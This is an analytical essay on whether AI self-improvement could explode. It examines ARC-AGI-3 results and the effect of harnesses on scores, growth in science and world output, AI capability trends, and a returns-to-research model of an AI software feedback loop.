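ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with abstract, turn-based games in which a player has to explore and work out the goal (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). Chollet, one of the designers, had suggested something similar in 2019, writing that a better test would let people and machines try out their ideas and would measure how much feedback they needed.

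ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to find out how many actions people need for each level. BestHub's *Humans Achieve 100% While Top AI Models Score Below 0.4% on ARC‑AGI‑3* gives the scoring rule as

score = min(1, (human actions / AI actions)²).

If people need 10 actions, an AI scores 25 per cent for using 20 and 1 per cent for using 100. So a score near zero can mean that a system failed to complete the levels or completed them very inefficiently.

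The highest launch score BestHub lists is 0.37 per cent, for a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in early July, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the software that connected it to the games.

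Other models soon did nearly as well. By mid-November, ARC Prize listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and GPT-6.2 at 100. The list doesn't show how each model was connected, but it uses the higher of GPT-6's two scores, so these results may not be comparable with the 62.7.

### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software that shows a model its situation, carries out its actions, and determines what it can remember. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, every company's model gets the same simple interface and keeps only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, the model's hidden reasoning carries over from one request to the next, and the software condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores and total costs at different settings for how much it reasons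 before acting.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Astra scored higher with the adapter at the lowest setting than with the Standard harness at the highest. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasizes this result and also points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness.

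The headline goes too far, however, because both the model and the harness made a large difference. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same two kinds of help tripled Sol's score, which still left it far behind Astra. With the Standard harness, Astra scored eight times as much as Sol.

This somewhat supports Chollet's thesis that intelligence is situated, since the same model did far better in different surroundings. But the adapter mainly lets the model remember its own thinking. It contains no game rules or advice about how to win. A person who forgot everything except a few notes after each move would also play badly, and if her memory came back, we would not say that her surroundings had become intelligent. ARC Prize's human players kept their memories throughout.

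Chollet's stronger claim was that surroundings set a hard limit on a mind. Here the limit moved because engineers wrote better software, which they can copy along with the model. After OpenAI published its July results, ARC Prize defended leaving such software out of its official scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize said a standard setup without any company's own settings keeps comparisons fair. With Astra, it began reporting results from both harnesses.

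ARC Prize also tried Astra with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find its way, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. This fits Chollet's view that people solve problems with external tools. But Astra made these tools itself during the game, so a system that needs tools doesn't always have to wait for a civilization to supply them.

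### What Chollet has changed his mind about

Chollet has changed his view of what AI systems can do more than his explanation of how they do it. In February 2024, in a post reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, he wrote that language models work "via memorization and interpolation". In June he told Carroll that fitting curves to data is a form of learning with "very, very low intelligence", because it needs so much data. Six months later he said that o3 had overcome the models' basic inability to recombine what they knew.

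He soon qualified this praise. In January 2025 he described ARC-AGI-1 as the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. He wrote that passing it showed a system had some of this ability, but showed "rather little" about how much. This is consistent with his 2019 definition. But some people had taken the earlier failures as a sign of how far machines were from human intelligence, and they had reason to expect a pass to mean more.

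Chollet still thinks that training larger models on more text is not enough. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, the abstract of a conference talk, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". The record largely supports him on this point, since the big gains on ARC came with reasoning models. But it doesn't show that progress has slowed, because developers found another method that worked.

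His expectations about timing have changed too. In the essay, he expected superhuman AI to take centuries of collective work. In the o3 post, he expected the abilities o3 had shown to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline". He gave no date for AGI in that post, but said it will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI.

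Chollet has made narrower points about self-improvement. In May 2024 he wrote that using language models to produce 100 times as many low-quality papers would slow science down. In December he said that o3 relied on reasoning examples labelled by people and could not teach itself as AlphaZero had. DeepSeek's R1-Zero soon weakened that objection because, after pretraining, it learned to reason better without worked solutions from humans. Chollet did not retract his argument against an intelligence explosion in any of these statements. ARC Prize is now considering how to test for recursive self-improvement, which doesn't imply that it expects such improvement to run away.

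### Better reasoning or better preparation

The high scores could mean that AI systems have become much better at reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Astra's play supports this, since with the adapter and maximum reasoning it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected machines to need much more exploration than people, even in games they solved. In a statement on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, said the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark and praised how efficiently it learned.

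In a 2026 Fast Company interview, quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet accused AI companies of achieving their gains on ARC-AGI-2 through "preemptive brute forcing", meaning that they tried to guess every possible task in advance. He expected them to do the same for ARC-AGI-3, at greater expense.

Several results fit this explanation. A network with about seven million parameters, which nobody would call generally intelligent, reached about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize. Skill at grid puzzles also doesn't carry over reliably to the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026 but only 2.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, though a poor harness for long games might explain part of that drop. A correct grid also doesn't prove that a system can reuse the rule in a closely related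 problem. *PotARCin* (2026) sets out to test whether systems can do this.

Cost is a weaker objection to Astra's result than it was to o3's. In 2024, o3 cost $4,560 per puzzle, about 900 times as much as a person. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. BestHub says the test has more than 150 games. If Astra's best run covered 150, it cost about $125 per game, or about ten times as much as a person. If it covered fewer, the gap was larger.

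Brute force during the games can't explain Astra's score, because every extra action lowers it, but practice on similar games beforehand might explain it. The speed at which AI systems have beaten successive versions of the test is consistent with either explanation.

| Version | Early score | Later score | From release to later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3, 0% | o3, 87.5% | 5 years |
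| ARC-AGI-2 | o3, about 3% | GPT-5.6, 92.5% | Under 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.37% | GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% with the adapter | 5 months |

The models may have become more general, or the companies may have become quicker at preparing them for a new test.

ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games make outright memorization unlikely, but they can't show how much practice on similar games a company gave its model.

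In his 2019 paper, Chollet argued that tests should contain problems that neither the system nor its developers had met before, because otherwise the developers' intelligence could be mistaken for the system's. If engineers at OpenAI or Google guess what a test will contain and train the system on similar problems, they have done part of the learning themselves.

Machines are starting to do some of that preparation. The model in *Absolute Zero* set its own practice problems, and Continual Harness, a system on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, rewrites its own instructions, memory and skills as it plays. It scored 20.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's public games in June 2026, when the best official scores on the unpublished games were still very low. Developers may have tuned such systems to the public games, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. The games also have fixed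 rules and goals, whereas a system that improved AI research would have to decide which problems were worth practising on.

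## Science and world output: do self-improving systems grow in a straight line?

A machine that chose its research problems well could still make slow progress if each discovery were harder than the last. Chollet thought this happens to every self-improving system, and his main evidence was science. Yudkowsky cited the world economy in reply. Researchers have tried to measure the growth of both science and the economy, and the results partly support each man.

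### Four shapes of growth

Growth is linear when a quantity rises by the same amount in every period, and exponential when it rises by the same percentage. It is faster than exponential when the percentage keeps rising. S-shaped growth looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. In the table, every quantity starts at 1. The linear one gains 1 per period, the exponential one doubles, the faster-than-exponential one grows by a factor of 2, then 3, then 4 and so on, and the S-shaped one has a ceiling of 20.

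| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Faster than exponential | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 720 | 39,916,800 |
| S-shaped | 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 12.5 | 19.6 |

After one period the four are almost equal, so a short record can't show which kind of growth is under way.

Whether growth counts as an explosion depends on its speed as well as the shape of its curve. A quantity that doubles every week and one that grows by 2 per cent a year are both growing exponentially, but only the first would count as an explosion. Chollet's claim that progress is linear would rule out both.

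### Chollet's case for a straight line

In a passage that the MIRI reply quotes, Chollet asked whether a self-improving system would grow exponentially, and answered that "no complex real-world system can be modeled as" X(*t* + 1) = *a* · X(*t*), with *a* above 1. Each period's value is the previous one times the fixed number *a*, so *a* = 1.05 means growth of 5 per cent per period.

Taken literally, the claim is true only in the very long run, because nothing can grow exponentially for ever with a finite supply of atoms, as Yudkowsky accepts. Over shorter periods it is too strong, and one of Chollet's own examples counts against it. An investor who earns 5 per cent a year and reinvests it all has more than 11 times as much money after 50 years. The example of empires supports his claim better, because a growing empire acquires longer borders and stronger enemies. Robots that build robots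 still need metal, electricity and buyers, so their growth depends on how quickly those can increase.

Chollet considered science the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. He wrote that physics made about as much progress from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000, that mathematics was not advancing much faster than in 1920, and that medicine had improved linearly for decades on almost every measure.

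Chollet explained this more fully in 2019 on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that science uses exponentially growing resources to produce linear progress, and that people who think progress is exponential are often counting papers or patents, which mostly reflect how many people work in science. He preferred to measure the "temporal density of significance", which adds up experts' ratings of the importance of each major discovery in a given period. If every decade scores 50 points, total progress grows in a straight line. Chollet said that Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, had done something like this and found flat curves in physics, biology and medicine.

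Chollet's warning about counting papers is sound. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) analysed papers on arXiv and found that the yearly number had grown fastest in AI. The number of results per paper, measured by figures, tables, theorems and lemmas, did not seem to have grown. If it stayed the same, more papers would still mean more results in total, but counting results can't show whether they matter.

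Chollet gave several reasons why science slows itself down. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first, newcomers have more to learn, larger communities spend more time communicating, and new experiments need more expensive equipment. He called this "exponential friction" and illustrated it with an engine that pushes harder as it accelerates but still has a top speed because of air friction.

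That comparison, though, predicts a ceiling rather than a straight line. For progress to stay linear, friction has to cancel the growth in resources almost exactly, decade after decade. Chollet suggested that resources adjust to keep it linear "because we as a community expect linear progress". When investment falls and progress slows, easier discoveries remain. If this is right, the straight line depends partly on what scientists and their funders expect, and a machine that kept investing regardless might not follow it.

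Chollet was also more cautious in the interview than in the essay, saying that he was offering an intuition and had no proof. When Fridman asked whether ability in one category of tasks could grow exponentially, Chollet said it was probably possible to some extent. This is a larger concession than it sounds, because AI research is one category of tasks.

### World output since the year 1000

Yudkowsky wrote that Chollet's claim was "falsified by a graph of world GDP on almost any timescale". GDP is the total value of goods and services an economy produces. He gave no figures, so the table uses estimates that the economic historian Angus Maddison spent decades compiling. They are in 1990 prices, and the growth rates are calculated from them.

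| Period | World output, start to end | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | $0.12 to 0.25 trillion | 0.1% | about 480 years |
| 1500–1820 | $0.25 to 0.69 trillion | 0.3% | about 215 years |
| 1820–1913 | $0.69 to 2.7 trillion | 1.5% | 47 years |
| 1913–1950 | $2.7 to 5.3 trillion | 1.8% | 38 years |
| 1950–1973 | $5.3 to 16 trillion | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973–2008 | $16 to 51 trillion | 3.4% | 21 years |

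The figures for the distant past are educated guesses, but no plausible correction would make the curve straight. If output had kept rising after 1820 by the same yearly amount as in the previous three centuries, it would have reached about $1 trillion in 2008, but the actual figure was more than 50 times that. Growth was faster than exponential until about 1973 and has since been roughly exponential, at a somewhat lower rate.

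An economy can grow exponentially only if every input it needs keeps up or people find a way to do without it. Yudkowsky also wrote that clever agents look for ways around such bottlenecks and often succeed, and that this is why the world economy has kept growing exponentially instead of running out of wheat in the year 1200.

Chollet could object that GDP is a poor measure of problem-solving, because a larger population produces more even if it learns nothing. But in Maddison's figures, world population grew more than sixfold between 1820 and 2008 and output per person about elevenfold, so population growth doesn't explain the whole increase in output. In any case, Chollet's equation was about complex systems in general, which include the economy.

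The slowdown after 1973 supports Chollet's argument more. A common explanation among growth economists is that for most of history, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. When richer families began having fewer children, extra income stopped producing extra people, which interrupted this feedback loop. This is the kind of bottleneck Chollet described. It ended the acceleration, but growth remained exponential.

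### Eighteen times the researchers

The best-known study of how much research it takes to keep an economy growing is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists. They defined research productivity as

growth rate / effective number of researchers,

where the effective number is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker.

Bloom and colleagues' clearest case is the computer chip. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. They found that keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen to less than an eighteenth of its level then. For the United States as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. They calculated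 that the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a steady rate.

These results strongly support half of Chollet's description. Resources grew exponentially, and each researcher contributed less to the growth rate. But the output was not linear, since doubling every two years for 40 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about a million.

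A technology that improved so much can show falling productivity because Bloom and colleagues treat a constant percentage gain as constant progress. If they had counted the transistors that each researcher added to a chip, they would have found productivity rising more than 50,000-fold. Both measures are valid. Percentages are more useful for explaining economic growth, but someone who wants to know how quickly machines gain capacity might prefer transistor counts.

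Output has grown exponentially along with its inputs, so Yudkowsky was right that it doesn't rise in a straight line, and Chollet was right that better tools have not sharply raised the growth rate. Boaz Barak gave real examples of scientific progress leading to more progress, but he didn't measure how strong this feedback is. Computers could help physicists a great deal and still only make up for the growing difficulty of physics.

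In Bloom and colleagues' data, the loop in which research raises income and income funds more research also didn't sustain itself. Research effort had to double every 13 years, while income per person, growing at about 2 per cent a year, doubled every 35. The United States made up most of the difference by putting a growing share of its workers and income into research, which can't continue indefinitely. Whether an AI research loop could sustain itself depends on how much progress each doubling of research effort brings.

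### Why science might slow down

Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science had looked linear, and he blamed bureaucracy. But Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in chips, farming, medicine and many individual companies, which makes bureaucracy hard to accept as the whole explanation. Chip makers in particular faced strong competition and had good reason to cut waste.

In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky mentioned two other possible causes. Physics may be running out of easy discoveries, and people can't hold everything known in their heads or copy it to newcomers. Software can be copied, so the work of training newcomers might almost disappear, but a shortage of easy discoveries would slow down any researcher, human or machine. Machines could also reduce the communication overhead Chollet described by exchanging information faster than people, though they would still have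 to coordinate their work. Bloom and colleagues measured the total decline in research productivity without dividing it among these causes, so their figures can't be applied directly to a workforce of machines.

Yudkowsky also applied his chimpanzee comparison to science, but it concerns only how high the limit is. A better scientist would advance faster at first but could still find further progress increasingly difficult.

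### Prizes and citations

The survey Chollet described in 2019 appeared in *The Atlantic* in November 2018 as *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*. Nielsen wrote it with Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. They asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields and say which was more important. Physicists favoured discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s. In chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the later twentieth century did slightly better than earlier ones. Collison and Nielsen concluded that science was producing its most important breakthroughs at a nearly constant rate, despite a vast increase in the time and money spent on it.

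The survey is weaker evidence for linear progress than Chollet made it sound. Each field gets at most one Nobel Prize a year, so the survey compares typical prizewinning discoveries and can't show whether there are now more discoveries of the same quality. Measuring Chollet's "density" would require counting those extra discoveries too. The comparisons also rank discoveries without measuring how far apart they are in importance, because a scientist gives the same answer whether one discovery was slightly more important than another or ten times more important.

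It is also unclear what the scientists were judging. If they rated each discovery by how much it changed the knowledge of its time, a steady series of equal ratings would mean exponential growth, as with Moore's law, because the changes are relative.

Citations provide a measure that doesn't depend on experts' opinions. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023). They called a paper disruptive if later researchers cite it without also citing the work it built on. In simplified form, the score is

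(*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*),

where *F* is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, *B* the number that cite both it and its references, and *R* the number that cite only its references. If these are 10, 30 and 60, the score is −0.2. A score of 1 means that the paper has entirely replaced its predecessors.

The average disruptiveness score for papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. This fits Chollet's account, which predicts that a rapidly growing workforce will produce a steady number of breakthroughs.

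Holst and colleagues disputed the result in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024). If a database lists no references for a paper, *B* and *R* are both zero and the paper scores 1. Holst and colleagues attributed the decline to these gaps, which are more common in older records. Park and his co-authors replied that the decline remains after allowing for the gaps. Even if they are right, the growing number of papers that authors cite affects the score whether or not science has changed. The study of chips is better evidence of rising difficulty, because a transistor count doesn't depend on citation habits.

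### One record of AI progress, two curves

The choice of scale matters even more for AI. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many tests into a single number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen in a straight line, by about 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training had also improved in a straight line, by about 6 points a year.

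Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They took 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, and looked for the capability *C* of each model and the difficulty *D* of each test that best fitted the equation

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model scores 50 per cent on a test when its capability equals the test's difficulty. The slope *α* is how sharply scores rise with capability. If *α* is 2 and the model's capability is one unit above the test's difficulty, it scores 88 per cent.

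The units are arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every *C* and *D* leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does multiplying every *C* and *D* by a positive constant and dividing *α* by the same constant. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable.

The shape of the trend is arbitrary too. Suppose we call a model's capability *K* = e^*C* and a test's difficulty *Q* = e^*D*. The equation then becomes

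score = *K*^*α* / (*K*^*α* + *Q*^*α*),

and it predicts exactly the same score for every model on every test. But whenever *C* rises in a straight line, *K* rises exponentially. No test result could show which is the real capability.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's first estimate, published in 2025, was that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since 2024.

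Ho and colleagues found that they could predict the horizon fairly well from their capability scores, using the formula

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58).

It accounts for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. It gives these results for four of their models.

| Model | Estimated capability | Predicted time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
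| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 8 minutes |
| o1, high setting | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| GPT-5, high setting | 2.65 | 3 hours |

Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, capability rises by less than half and the Epoch index by 20 points, while the predicted horizon grows 22-fold. If the formula still holds for newer models, a gain of 14 points a year means that the horizon doubles about every four months. Chollet could cite the index as evidence of linear progress, and Yudkowsky could cite the horizon of the same models as evidence of exponential progress.

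Hours of human work are easier to interpret than index points, and employers pay for them. But a two-hour task isn't necessarily twice as hard as a one-hour task, and METR's estimates depend on which tasks it includes. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software in January, the measured trend became steeper although the models were the same. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent.

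### Bends in the trend

A sudden change of speed is better evidence than the shape of a curve, because a sharp bend remains visible on any smooth scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a change by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later results. The data came from the index, METR's time horizon, a set of mathematics tests and WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks.

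Progress on the first three measures had sped up. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, gave the best predictions, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the analysis couldn't establish a precise growth rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models.

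Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's horizon, so a straight line in that analysis means the horizon in minutes grows exponentially, and an exponential curve would mean it grows much faster than exponentially.

The bend shows that AI progress can speed up, but not that AI caused the speed-up. People invented the training method behind reasoning models, and one such invention could produce a single jump and a steeper line. If each improvement hastened the next, the line should bend repeatedly. The gains Epoch AI found were also mainly in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers.

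AI cyber capability shows some signs of repeated acceleration. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. Growth that keeps beating an exponential trend is faster than exponential, but the institute said it was unclear whether two models amounted to a new trend.

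### Have discoveries accelerated?

Chollet's claim was about what science achieves, which tests of AI systems' abilities don't measure. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for faster progress in public records of discoveries in software security, mathematics and algorithms. Their METR note, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), checks for changes of slope around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain.

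The clearest acceleration was in finding vulnerabilities, flaws in software that an attacker could use.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

The share of flaws credited to AI varies. METR confirmed 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws as AI discoveries, but only 1.3 per cent of Microsoft's carry any mention of AI. Serious flaws increased more slowly than minor ones. The number of reported flaws grew by 45 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers are known to have exploited grew by only 10 per cent. Attackers may take months to use a new flaw, so the gap could narrow.

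Monthly combinatorics submissions to the archive that Brand studied roughly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743. Chollet would point out that this measures activity, and lists of open problems in mathematics are a better guide to progress. AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, which Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved in three or more dimensions with a counterexample. These results are strong evidence against Chollet's 2024 statement that language models "cannot invent anything", but weaker evidence of acceleration, because such lists are short and mathematicians solve few of the problems in any year.

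METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running records of algorithmic progress. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and that rate has not changed recently. Gurobi, a program for solving planning problems, became 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 per cent faster in its yearly releases from 2022 to 2025. In a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI systems have been credited with five contributions, which account for a fairly small share of the total gain.

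The choice of scale also affects how these records look. A steady gain of 50 Elo points a year looks linear, but it multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.33 each year. Another of the seven records tracks the exponent for how the work of multiplying large matrices grows with their size. Mathematicians lowered the best proven upper bound on it from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.38 in 1990, and six improvements since 2010 have lowered the bound by only 0.0024. The exponent can't go below 2, so progress on this measure has to level off eventually.

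The result for algorithms matters most to the dispute, because making programs more efficient is the closest of the three fields to AI improving AI. Cunningham and Rush found the result puzzling, since AI companies had reported many such gains. They suggest that people may have spent far more on searching for vulnerabilities, that some problems may suit language models better than others, or that some records may be too poor to show a change. Chollet's explanation would be that mature algorithms have few easy improvements left.

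Companies may also be keeping their best discoveries secret, and a public contest can't show how quickly algorithms are improving inside an AI laboratory. METR later studied Anthropic from the inside, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's own version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

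## Bottlenecks and diminishing returns: models of the feedback loop

If a company's models start improving 1.9 times as fast, that may be one large gain or the start of a series in which each gain brings the next one sooner. Chollet expected any such series to stall. He wrote, in a passage that the MIRI reply quotes, that when one part of a system improves itself, "other parts of the system will inevitably start acting as bottlenecks". Neither he nor Yudkowsky said how much a bottleneck would slow the loop down. Economists and others have since modeled the loop, and in their models the answer depends mostly on one number.

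### A model with one parameter

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computer chips. Let *A* be the quality of the software, measured by how much research the chips can do with it. If a new program lets the same chips run twice as many equally good researchers, *A* has doubled. Let *E* be the total research effort to date, and assume that

*A* = *E*^*r*.

The parameter *r*, the returns to research, is the number of times software quality doubles when total effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as good. If *r* is ½, doubling the software's quality takes four times the effort.

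The AI does the research, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to *A*. With suitable units, d*E*/d*t* = *A*, and therefore

d*A*/d*t* = *r* · *E*^(*r* − 1) · *A* = *r* · *A*^(1 − 1/*r*) · *A*.

Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, *r* · *A*^(1 − 1/*r*). When *r* is 1, the exponent is zero, so the growth rate is constant and *A* grows exponentially. When *r* is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and *A* reaches infinity in a finite time in the equation. When *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls. When *r* is ½, the growth rate halves each time *A* doubles, so *A* gains the same amount every month, which is Chollet's straight line. In general, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/*r*), which is about 1.12 if *r* is 1.2 and 0.74 if *r* is 0.7.

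The table shows what this means in practice. Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as good.

| *r* | Type of growth | Effort per doubling, relative to the last | Time per doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Linear | 4 | 2 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | Between linear and exponential | 2.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | Exponential | 2 | 1 | 10 months |
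| 1.2 | Explosive | 1.8 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 3 | Explosive | 1.3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months |

In every row, each doubling takes more research effort than the one before. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second takes only three papers, that doubling lasts 1.5 months, and later ones keep getting shorter. *A* would then become infinite after eight months.

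Diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same point about progress in general, which can get faster per year even as each improvement takes more work. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the workforce.

The model counts against Chollet's claim of linear progress, because progress is linear only if *r* is exactly ½, and there is no obvious reason why it should be. He could answer that people adjust their efforts to keep progress steady, as he suggested about science. Forethought raises a similar possibility for exponential growth: people might slow AI research down whenever it seemed too fast and speed it up whenever it seemed too slow, much as governments adjusted restrictions during the COVID pandemic. But both explanations assume that people control the pace.

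The model holds the number of chips fixed, although companies keep buying more, and this makes it too pessimistic about growth. It also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, that experiments need no extra computing power, and that new software is ready to use immediately, all of which make it too optimistic. Finally, it treats *r* as a constant, but Forethought points out that *r* must eventually fall to zero, since there is some limit to what a given set of chips can do. An explosion would continue only until *r* dropped below 1, and nobody knows how good the software would be by then.

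### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before machines take over the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human effort has grown. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, collected estimates, mostly from Epoch AI, for several kinds of software.

| Software | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
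| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of training data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles of the "satisfiability" type | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is very rough. The typical algorithm became 28 per cent more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives 4. Forethought gives most weight to image recognition, where the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. The image recognition estimate concerns the efficiency of training a system, whereas the model above concerns the efficiency of running one.

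Forethought then adjusts these figures by judgement. Better training methods combine with later improvements, such as better prompts and tools, which might double *r*. Counting new abilities might double it again, because the estimates include only savings in computing power, giving a range of about 1 to 4. But all the historical progress took place while computing power was growing quickly, so the estimates may credit researchers with some progress that came from having more chips. For a fixed stock of chips, Forethought lowers its range to about 0.5 to 2.

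That range runs from linear growth to an explosion, so it can't settle the argument, but it makes both extremes of the 2017 debate hard to defend. Someone who calls an explosion impossible has to show that *r* is below 1, and someone who calls it unquestionable has to show that *r* is above 1 and will stay there.

### Thorstad's case for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, because he thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only how fast they would improve after that. He cites a model by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18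 months.

He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish get caught first. One of his examples is drug research, where a billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. He also cites computer chips, where Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen eighteen-fold.

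The chip example is weaker than it looks. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That makes *r* about 5, and Forethought quotes similar estimates of 5 to 7 for computer hardware. For the American economy as a whole, where research effort had to double every 13 years and income per person doubled every 35, *r* is less than 0.4. Research productivity fell in both cases, but *r* is above the threshold for chips and below it for the economy. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but the model already accounts for this, and his evidence doesn't show that they get harder to find fast enough to prevent an explosion in AI software.

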